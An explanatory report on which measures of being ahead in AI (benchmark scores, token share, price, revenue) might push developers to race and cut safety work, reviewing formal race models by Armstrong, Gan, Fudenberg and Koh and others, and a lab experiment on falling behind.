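# Which measures of being ahead in AI drive racing and cuts to safety work

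## Four ways to be ahead in AI, and how they can disagree

An AI race is a competition between companies, or between countries, to build and spread more capable AI systems before their rivals do. The best-known competitors are the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Xiaomi. All of them make large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Governments also speak of a race. At a 2025 event titled "Winning the AI Race", President Trump declared that America had started the race and would win it. Axios, in *AI's global race in the dark*, objected that nobody had named a finish line. In the race to the moon, anyone could check whether a man had walked on it, but AI companies don't agree on what "smart" means.

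People who work on AI safety worry about races because testing a new model for dangerous abilities and building safeguards against misuse take time and staff that could go into releasing it sooner. A developer that sees a rival ahead may feel racing pressure, the pull to develop or release sooner because of a rival's position. Safety corner-cutting means responding to that pressure by testing less, installing fewer safeguards, weakening commitments or disclosing less than planned or promised.

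Being ahead in AI can mean having the most capable model, the most usage, the lowest price or the most revenue. A company may react to one of these measures and ignore the others, so it matters which one its managers watch.

### Capability lead

The company with the capability lead has the model that scores best on hard tests called benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a thousand expert-level exam questions or a batch of changes to make to real software, with a method for grading the answers. No single benchmark covers much, so the research group Epoch AI and the independent testing company Artificial Analysis each combine many into one score.

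The Epoch Capabilities Index puts 41 benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI, in its *Overview*, describes how. Wherever the same models have taken two different benchmarks, the results reveal which is harder, and a model earns more for doing well on the harder one. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and a model's expected score on a benchmark is

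1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore get 50%. The slope sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, a rise from 140 to 150 on the index takes the expected score from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, which has a gentler slope, the same rise takes it from 39% to 59%. Epoch fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and it updates the data periodically. (Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, funded the paper behind the method. Epoch owns the index and runs it independently.)

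When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place in Epoch AI's scores with 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead is about seven weeks of progress. A lead that small could also be noise, because Epoch attaches a 90% range to nearly every score, and for several earlier record-holders those ranges span roughly three to five points. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the scores by subject and finds Astra ahead in mathematics but Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164, so a reader could honestly report either company as the leader.

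The main flaw of benchmarks is that they stop distinguishing the best models once those models get nearly everything right. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for this reason on September 4. It now lists 14 retired tests or versions of tests in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Scores can also rise without a matching gain in ability if published questions end up in the text a model learns from, or if a developer tunes the model towards them. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27, tests with private questions or held-out answers made up 60% of the score.

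That change of version reversed the order of two models. On October 23 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's new model had scored 55 on the old version, two points above GPT-6 Astra and three behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, on the new version, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46 points and Astra had 57, though neither model had changed. The claim that China had nearly drawn level therefore fit the old scores but not the new ones.

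Leakage seems the obvious explanation. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also suggests this. It covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and which include most of the leading Chinese models. It finds that they are 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on private tests, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Private tests may differ in other ways, such as having longer and messier tasks, so gaming may not explain the whole gap.

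In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the same distance in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a companion scale for comparisons over time. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day for every day that nothing new comes out. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4.

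Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, and an average gap of eight points. At the long-run trend of 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months, so converting points into months this way gives only a rough answer. Raschka points out that both measures also leave out models that a laboratory has built but not released. This is a serious omission for a question about racing, because managers know about their own laboratory's unreleased models and outsiders don't.

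A lab can also catch up on older tests while still trailing the newest models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, scored past models on the benchmarks of their own period. It found that DeepSeek V3 had matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, with 94.1 points against 95.5. By then OpenAI had released o1-mini and o1, its first models that reason at length before answering.

The lead also changes quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 was first on the new Artificial Analysis index on October 27 with 58 points. The next day Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), although only selected users could try Carbon. By November 11 Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, at 65. A different selection of tasks gives a different winner. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models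 on 206 tasks from 11 commercially valuable fields and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they called it bad at software engineering.

None of these scores measures usefulness directly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

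### Deployment share

Deployment share is a company's or country's share of AI use. Analysts measure it by users, paying customers, or tokens, which are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

Most public token counts come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. In *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*, an opinion piece for Fortune, the venture investor Mark Minevich (2026) reported that Chinese models took the top five places there in July and carried more than 60% of the weekly traffic of over 20 trillion tokens. A year earlier, American models had carried about 70%. By mid-July, American firms on the platform were sending 58% of their tokens to Chinese models.

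OpenRouter is one marketplace and probably doesn't represent AI use as a whole. Its data leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly, banks that buy from Anthropic, and companies that run downloaded models on their own machines. Developers who use a marketplace presumably shop around, which favours cheap models. But not all of the missing use belongs to American companies. Minevich notes that Alibaba's Qwen has become the most downloaded family of open models, so adding ChatGPT back in would not be enough to correct OpenRouter's shares.

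Tokens are also a flawed unit, because a wordy model uses more of them for the same work. The developer Andrew O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 produced almost four times the median number of tokens in Artificial Analysis' tests. User counts ignore how much each person uses AI, so someone who asks one question a week counts as much as someone who keeps several AI agents busy all day. Companies publish user counts when they choose to, so there is no regular series to compare with OpenRouter's weekly figures.

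### Cost per token

Cost per token is what a customer pays for a given amount of text a model processes. Developers publish it as a list price per million tokens, with a higher rate for output than for input, so "$3/$15" means $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. They usually set a new price with each new model.

List prices are easy to compare and easy to misread, since models need very different numbers of tokens for the same job. Cost per task corrects for this, and Artificial Analysis calculates it whenever it runs its tests. Three cases from autumn 2026 give an idea of how far the two can diverge:

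- Google priced Gemini 4 Neon 25% below the standard price of Gemini 4 Carbon. Neon wrote about 15% more text per task, so the cost per task fell by only 17%, from $7.76 to $6.44, as Artificial Analysis found in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).
- Anthropic kept the standard price of Claude Fable 5.1 the same as Fable 5's, and cut the price of re-reading stored text. Artificial Analysis (2026) nevertheless found it 20% dearer per task, because it wrote about 1.7 times as much.
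- OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra needed a third of the tokens on coding tasks and cost about the same per task. On the broader Intelligence Index the saving did not make up for the price.

Discounts also make it harder to tell which model is cheaper. Neon's price was below Carbon's regular price, but on the day Neon came out it cost 50% more per token than Carbon, which Google was selling at half price until November 30.

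Chinese developers have competed hard on price, and their list prices are usually much lower. Minevich cites OpenRouter's analysts, who put Chinese open models 60% to 90% below the leading American ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens, against $5.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Chinese models do less well on cost per task. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists the models that no other model beats on both score and cost per task. On November 17, most of them were OpenAI's, the rest were Anthropic's and Meta's, and none were Chinese. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese model, had the same $2/$10 list price as OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol.

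### Revenue

Revenue is the total that customers pay a company. Fast-growing AI companies usually quote annualized revenue, which scales the current month or quarter up to a year, so a company that takes in $2.5 billion in a month reports $30 billion. *AI's endless game of thrones* (Axios, April 2026) reported that Anthropic had reached $30 billion in annualized revenue eight months ahead of its own target and had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses. When a company is growing that fast, one month's revenue is a poor guide to what it will collect over a year.

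A company can also have high revenue and still lose money, because running models takes chips and electricity. According to Axios, OpenAI's finance chief had privately questioned whether the company could pay for its future computing contracts unless revenue grew faster. Executives can check their own company's figures every day, while outsiders learn them irregularly from announcements, leaks and the press.

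### Who was ahead in autumn 2026

The usage and list-price figures below are from the summer, and the revenue figure is from April. All three were changing quickly, so they are weaker evidence for the autumn than the rest.

| Measure | Who led | Figure | Date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, Epoch Capabilities Index | Anthropic and OpenAI | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the top two places | November | Hong |
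| Capability, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, GPT-6.2 Astra about 62, Gemini 4 Neon 61 | November 11–18 | O’Shei; Artificial Analysis; Artificial Analysis |
| Capability, open-weight models only | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best closed models | December 3 | Raschka |
| Deployment share, tokens on OpenRouter | Chinese developers | Over 60% | July–August | Minevich |
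| Cost per token, list price | Chinese developers | 60–90% below leading American models | August | Minevich |
| Cost per task | OpenAI | Most of the best combinations of score and cost | November 17 | Artificial Analysis |
| Revenue from businesses | Anthropic | Ahead of OpenAI; $30 billion annualized revenue in total | April | Axios |

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company that was ahead on some measures and behind on others, so whether it should have felt behind that autumn depends on which measure its managers used. It had the top model in November and had passed OpenAI in revenue from businesses by the spring. In the summer it had only about 12% of the tokens on OpenRouter, but those tokens brought in roughly half of the money spent there. Its best model, Fable 5.2, was also among the most expensive to use. It had the same $8/$40 list price as GPT-6.2 Astra and cost $26.54 per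 task, about four times as much as Neon.

A country can also be ahead on one measure and behind on another. An American official could see in the capability rows that the US leads China's best open-weight model by about three months, yet conclude from the OpenRouter figures that the US has lost the market.

Governments also use a fifth yardstick, chips and computing power, though some American officials define winning as market share. Chips suit governments because they can count them and restrict their sale, which they can't do with benchmark scores. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in 2025 for controls on exports of American chips to China, warning of what an authoritarian government might do if its companies matched the United States in AI. The controls do limit Chinese developers. Axios, in *Why AI's winners won't be decided by benchmarks*, listed the lack of Nvidia's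 latest chips among their main handicaps. Minevich argues that this scarcity forced them to make their models efficient, which helped make the models cheap. If that is right, America's lead in chips is part of the reason its models cost more than China's.

### What a claim about racing has to establish

Suppose a company loses first place on a leaderboard on Monday and releases a new model on Thursday. Reporters will call it a race, and they may be right. To show it, they would need to establish a chain of four steps:

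1. A measure moved. The rival's score, share, price or revenue changed, by more than the noise.
2. Somebody with the power to decide noticed the change and cared about it.
3. A release date or the amount of safety work then changed.
4. The change would not have happened anyway.

The last step is the hardest. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, one day after Artificial Analysis had ranked GPT-6.2 Astra above Google's best model. The timing may be a coincidence, though it looks like a reply, because Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, and at that pace some Google release was bound to fall within days of some rival's. A company also can't train a model overnight. At short notice it can change only the launch date, by days or perhaps weeks, and the testing it had planned for those days. An event study tries to separate reaction from coincidence by comparing behaviour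 just before and after a dated event with what one would have expected without it. That expectation is hard to estimate when every month is full of releases.

A second difficulty is that the measures move together. In late 2025 OpenAI declared an internal "code red" to speed up its response to Google's new Gemini model. Google's models had overtaken OpenAI's on performance, and Google was also taking consumer business from ChatGPT. The alarm was real, so the second step holds, but it is much less clear whether benchmark scores or departing users caused the alarm. An alarm, or even an earlier release, is evidence only of racing pressure, because a company can speed up by moving engineers off other products without changing its safety testing.

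Evidence of corner-cutting has to come from the safety work itself. An outsider can look for:

- fewer days between the finished model and its release, or less time for outside evaluators
- planned tests that the developer skipped, or ran only on an earlier version of the model
- a release without the misuse filters, monitoring or security that the developer had said it would have in place
- a rewritten safety framework (the company's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before training, internal use or release) that asks less of the same model
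- a report of test results that comes out after the model does, or leaves out what earlier reports included, or never appears
- less access for outside evaluators, or tighter limits on what they may publish
- fewer safety staff, or less computing power for safety research, than the company had promised

All of these have to be judged against a baseline. A test that takes a day because the developer has automated it is no worse than one that used to take a week, and a developer that never promised outside testing has not cut its safety work by going without, even if that is unwise. Some changes are also easier to see than others. Anyone who saved the old version of a safety framework can compare it with the new one line by line, whereas staffing and computing power mostly become known when a company publishes them or an employee talks. The public record will therefore tend to show weakened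 promises more reliably than reductions in the work done to keep unchanged ones.

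## What formal models of a race predict

A formal model describes an imaginary race precisely enough to calculate who would gain by speeding up. The calculation shows what would have to be true of a real race before a given kind of lead should matter, but it isn't evidence that any company ever reacted to a rival. Modelers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. Economists have studied races to invent things this way since around 1980. The AI versions add a disaster that hurts every competitor, whoever causes it.

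### How a lead pays for safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. The race has four steps:

1. Each team has a capability c, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so every bit of safety costs an equal amount of performance.
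4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' safety levels don't affect the risk, because the other teams never finish.

A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's win. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

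Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing. If it chooses s, the second team has to make up the distance D, so it can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − D. If it stays behind instead, it can expect (1 − e)s, which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that is worth to a loser. Overtaking pays only if

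s − D > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > D/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety level, s, to D/e before the second team has a reason to challenge it, up to the maximum safety level of 1.

With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% risk of disaster. A lead of 0.6 lowers the risk to 40%. The leader with the 0.2 lead can't be more careful because, if it chose s = 0.3, its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.1. The rival would prefer that nearly 10% chance of success to losing, which is worth nothing at e = 1. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level that a given lead allows, so at e = 0.5 a lead of 0.2 leaves a 60% risk and a lead of 0.5 leaves none.

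Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a special case of a more general model, and also finds that the second team chooses a precaution level of (1 − e)D/e, which means no precautions when e = 1. The second team's lack of precautions is harmless if only one team finishes the race, but it could cause harm among AI companies, because they all release their models.

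D is measured in the performance that a team gives up by going from no precautions to complete ones, so a benchmark lead can't be used directly in the formula. How much a lead reduces risk depends on how long the safety work takes. GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead on Epoch AI's index was worth about seven weeks of progress. If complete precautions would have delayed a release by six months, seven weeks is a D of about 0.27, and the risk at e = 1 is 73%. If they would have delayed it by only five weeks, the leader could have taken all of them and still finished first.

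### What the competitors know about each other

Real teams often don't know how capable their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't even know that, perhaps because nobody can tell yet which research will succeed. The table gives the winner's safety level in each case (never more than 1) and the average risk for two teams in two sample races.

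| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Risk if e = 1, µ = 2 | Risk if e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | c/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 78% |
| Everybody's | D/e | 42% | 67% |

The risks are lower in the first race because a high µ means that teams differ so much in skill that skimping on safety gains them relatively little. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in both races. The order of the other two conditions differs between the races because each is dangerous in a different situation. When capabilities are public, the risk is high if the top two teams are close. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, so the outcome is dangerous only if every team is weak, since a weak team must then win.

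There is no luck in this race: the team with the higher score wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this. If two states have scores of k₁ and k₂ after subtracting safety, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. At low values of m, giving up safety buys almost no extra chance of winning, and nobody does it. Risk mostly rises with m.

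Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's positions. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut precautions when they learn they are close. In the main numerical example, public knowledge of positions is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer when m is lower.

The paper illustrates this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Such cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it, but this one shows a government racing because it wrongly believed its rival was ahead.

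It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. First place on the Artificial Analysis index changed hands several times within weeks in autumn 2026, and no leading company dropped out, which suggests low decisiveness (a low m). A manager who expects the first system past some threshold to settle the race would still see a high m in those same weeks, and the model depends on what the manager believes.

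A bigger lead doesn't always make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this line of work finds that a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. A very hostile state that is far behind may risk deploying early because it has little to lose.

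### How much of the speed comes from wanting to win

Even a company without rivals would have some reason to hurry, because money now is worth more than money later. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate that motive from the ones that competition adds.

In Gan's model, three labs go through a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can do the work of a machine-learning engineer and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a lab that moves faster reaches each dangerous stage knowing less about safety. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If there is none, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a commercial prize Π. Arriving early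 improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. With Gan's numbers, a lab a year ahead of two tied rivals wins it 55% of the time.

Each lab has to decide whether to take one more month. It does so if the month reduces the total hazard by more than a certain hurdle, which has three parts:

- **Discounting.** Waiting for the money costs r, or 0.25% a month.
- **Shared hazard.** A lab that slows down alone pays the full cost of its own delay but removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by slowing down together. With N labs this adds (N − 1)r, or 0.5%.
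- **The contest.** A month's delay also gives rivals a better chance at the prize. This adds κ(N − 1)π, where κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, it comes to 7.5%.

The hurdle for a racing lab is therefore about 8.3%. For a rule that set one speed for all the labs, the hurdle would be only the first part, 0.25%, because slowing every lab equally doesn't change any lab's odds and removes the whole danger.

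| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only (no shared-hazard problem) | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Shared-hazard problem only (no contest) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months is worked out here from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

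The 18 months that racing labs take in the table is an input to the model, not a prediction. It comes, with the 75%, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would put exactly half of their computing power into research. The 69 months is a result, as is the finding that discounting and shared hazard together justify a hurdle of only 0.75%, too low to explain such a fast race. The model attributes the rest to the contest because it includes no other motive. If real labs hurry out of national rivalry or scientific ambition, or because they think the danger is small, the calculation would attribute that to the contest too.

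The contest's share also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the shared-hazard problem is solved first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65%. The two shares differ because the causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times the weight to every private reason for speed, including the prize, so removing either cause stops most of the racing.

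The contest's share also depends on the assumed danger. When Gan reruns the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the share falls to 69% if the contest is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, or 44% on average. The share reaches zero when the probability is about 11.8%, and below that labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even with no prize to win. Surveys of AI researchers have median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the probability for a takeoff at full speed should be higher than these general estimates. But if the people running the labs privately hold estimates like the researchers', the model can explain their speed without a contest.

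### More competitors

Adding a lab raises the hurdle in two ways. Each lab's restraint removes a smaller share of the total danger, and a head start can take the prize from one more rival. In Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Research takes 11% of computing power with two labs, 50% with three and 95%, the model's maximum, with four. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%.

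These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger, the contest part of the hurdle peaks at three labs, and research shares can fall after that. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. In it, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for each one. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition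 may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always speeds up arrival in this model. It also makes the result safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but more dangerous when there are many. This matters for arguments about revenue, because revenue gives a company most of its freedom to spend on both speed and safety.

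The two models give partly different results on whether one careful company can slow the rest. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can commit credibly to safer, slower development, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut in speed by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the business each lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. The baseline numbers happen to fall exactly on the boundary between these cases. Rivals do slow down after a large cut, but only partway. When one lab drops to the pace of the common rule, the others slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone.

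Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as before. Audits might lower the risk by making labs do more safety research. But even if every lab put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, racing would still carry a 54% risk, because the labs would give up some of the extra safety to go faster. With the same safety effort under a common rule, the risk would be 4%.

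This conclusion follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that a lab's earnings don't depend on audits. If a bad audit result could delay a release or frighten customers, labs would gain less from rushing. Gan also says that the model can't be used to judge how well the audits would work.

### Openness, and models that nobody outside has seen

In Gan's model, complete openness works as well as the common rule. If every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, they all work from the same frontier, so research gives no lab a head start and the contest disappears. The shared-hazard problem also disappears, because each lab's research brings forward everyone's arrival and adds to everyone's danger in the same proportion.

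Today's open-weight releases differ greatly from this. Companies that publish an AI model's parameters usually keep some research to themselves and publish after a delay, and each month of delay restores part of the head start. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the formal model leaves out.

A firm can also be open with its rival about how capable its models are without revealing how to build them. This can make things worse in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that it helps. The results differ because the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other. Each can change its speed at any time, from a full stop to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, which is below 1. Once the leading firm's capability passes the level that safety research has reached, a disaster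 can happen that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

Pacing here means advancing no faster than safety research does. If both firms do it, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), since the rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss. A leader that paces while its rival races on gives up more, (1 − g)α. What happens depends on how these two costs compare with the hazard that racing creates, expressed as a single rate:

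- If the hazard is below both costs, racing is stable and lasting pacing is not.
- If it lies between them, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If it is above both, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

In one example, the hazard is 0.9, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which makes the two costs 0.5 and 1. Both firms would do better if both paced, but a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. Firms in this middle range can therefore end up either racing or pacing with the same technology and the same danger, depending on what each expects the other to do. Talk about who is winning could change those expectations, and so affect whether the firms race, even if nobody's position changed.

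In the middle range, firms keep pacing because each would see the other break away and would start racing in response. A breakaway is harder to see if companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a fixed delay L between building a model and deploying it. A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can notice. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed (g = 1/2) and the delay is six months, the secret lead equals three months of full-speed development. Above a certain length of delay, firms do better by racing secretly, so they stop pacing.

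Raschka pointed out that public measures of the capability lead also miss these unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the delay. But racing remains stable however short the delay is, so a company that saw all of its rival's internal models might still choose to race.

A companion model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes instead that the danger comes from developing the technology and that a firm that stops can't start again. Restraint then depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops and being confident that the other is rational.

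### Which measure should matter

None of these models includes benchmarks, tokens or prices, so applying them means deciding which part of the model each measure corresponds to. The capability lead is the easiest to match. It corresponds to a competitor's position, which is D for Armstrong and colleagues and months of head start for Gan. Revenue and deployment share are better understood as the prize a company hopes to gain from its position. Price affects how much that prize is worth, since a company can win most of the world's AI use at low prices and still earn little from it.

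If the first company to reach some level of AI will gain nearly all the rewards, the capability lead should drive behaviour, and the race is most dangerous when two companies are almost tied. Current market share should hardly matter, so a developer with a weaker model is behind even if it handles most of the tokens on OpenRouter.

If customers can easily switch to whichever model is better or cheaper next month, being first is worth much less. Halving κ in Gan's model cuts the research share from 50% to 8% and the risk from 75% to 49%, while doubling it raises the research share to the 95% limit. The shift to Chinese models on OpenRouter suggests that some customers switch readily, though a bank that has built its systems around one company's model may stay for years.

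Revenue that goes only to the winner gives a company a reason to race, but revenue it would keep even in second place gives it a reason to be careful, because it could lose that revenue in a catastrophe. With κ unchanged, lowering the prize's share of total value from a half to a quarter cuts the risk to 49%, and raising it to three quarters increases the risk to 81%. A company with a large, secure income should therefore feel less pressure to race than one whose income depends on staying in first place, even if the two earn the same amount.

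Cheaper rivals could either slow the race or speed it up. Only the size of the prize relative to the ordinary business matters in this model, so a price war that shrank both equally would leave the labs' speed unchanged. If cheap models limit what labs can charge for even the best model, the prize shrinks and the race should slow. If cheap models take the everyday work but customers still pay a premium for the best model, being first matters more and the race should speed up. Anthropic has a small share of OpenRouter's tokens but a large share of the spending, which looks more like the second case.

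Gan's model leaves current customer revenue out of the labs' payoff, so it can't show whether a bad quarter or a loss of users would make a lab hurry. In the model, a lab can take computing power away from its customers without losing any income that counts towards its payoff. A real company has to pay for chips and electricity. Counting its income might slow it down, because research uses chips that could be serving customers, or speed it up, because a better model brings in more customers. Gan lists service revenue among the things that could change the result.

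The models also can't show that racing harms safety work, because they assume a conflict between speed and safety. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues subtract safety directly from performance, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make the two compete for the same resources. Competitors in these three models cut back on safety. Labs in Gan's model can't, because their safety share is fixed at 5%, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. Racing is dangerous in the last two models only because capability gets too far ahead of what safety researchers have had time to learn.

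In practice, how much safety work hurts a company's position in the race depends on the kind of work. Months of outside testing before a release do set the company back. But work that makes a model more reliable may help sell it, and a test that runs automatically overnight causes almost no delay. If all safety work were like these last two kinds, a company could take complete precautions however close its rival was.

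## Experiments in which people fall behind

Competitors in formal models calculate their best reply to a rival. Real people may not, so economists have run experiments in which paid volunteers race each other. The volunteers are mostly students or online workers playing for a few pounds or dollars. Their choices can show whether people who fall behind tend to take more risks, but they don't show what an AI company would do.

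### A race with a safe move and an unsafe one

The closest match to the AI race comes from Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them at random, and told each to act as a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same moment and then saw what the other had done. The rules were:

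- A Safe move took the player 1 step forward and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned between 1 and 2 points more in that round.
- The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.
- The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Tied players got 50 points each.
- A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

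When the maximum risk was 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in two thirds of the rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. Players who tied faced the same kind of risk, but losers faced none.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions, and both failed. They expected more Safe moves when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected players' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict who would choose Unsafe, but it didn't. The rate of Unsafe choices is remarkable in the 90% version, where two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 each for two who always chose Safe.

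The researchers added the 10% version afterwards, and its Unsafe rate was 64%, which is significantly higher in a simple comparison. But they ran the versions at different times with different mixes of people, and the difference was no longer significant once they controlled for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk.

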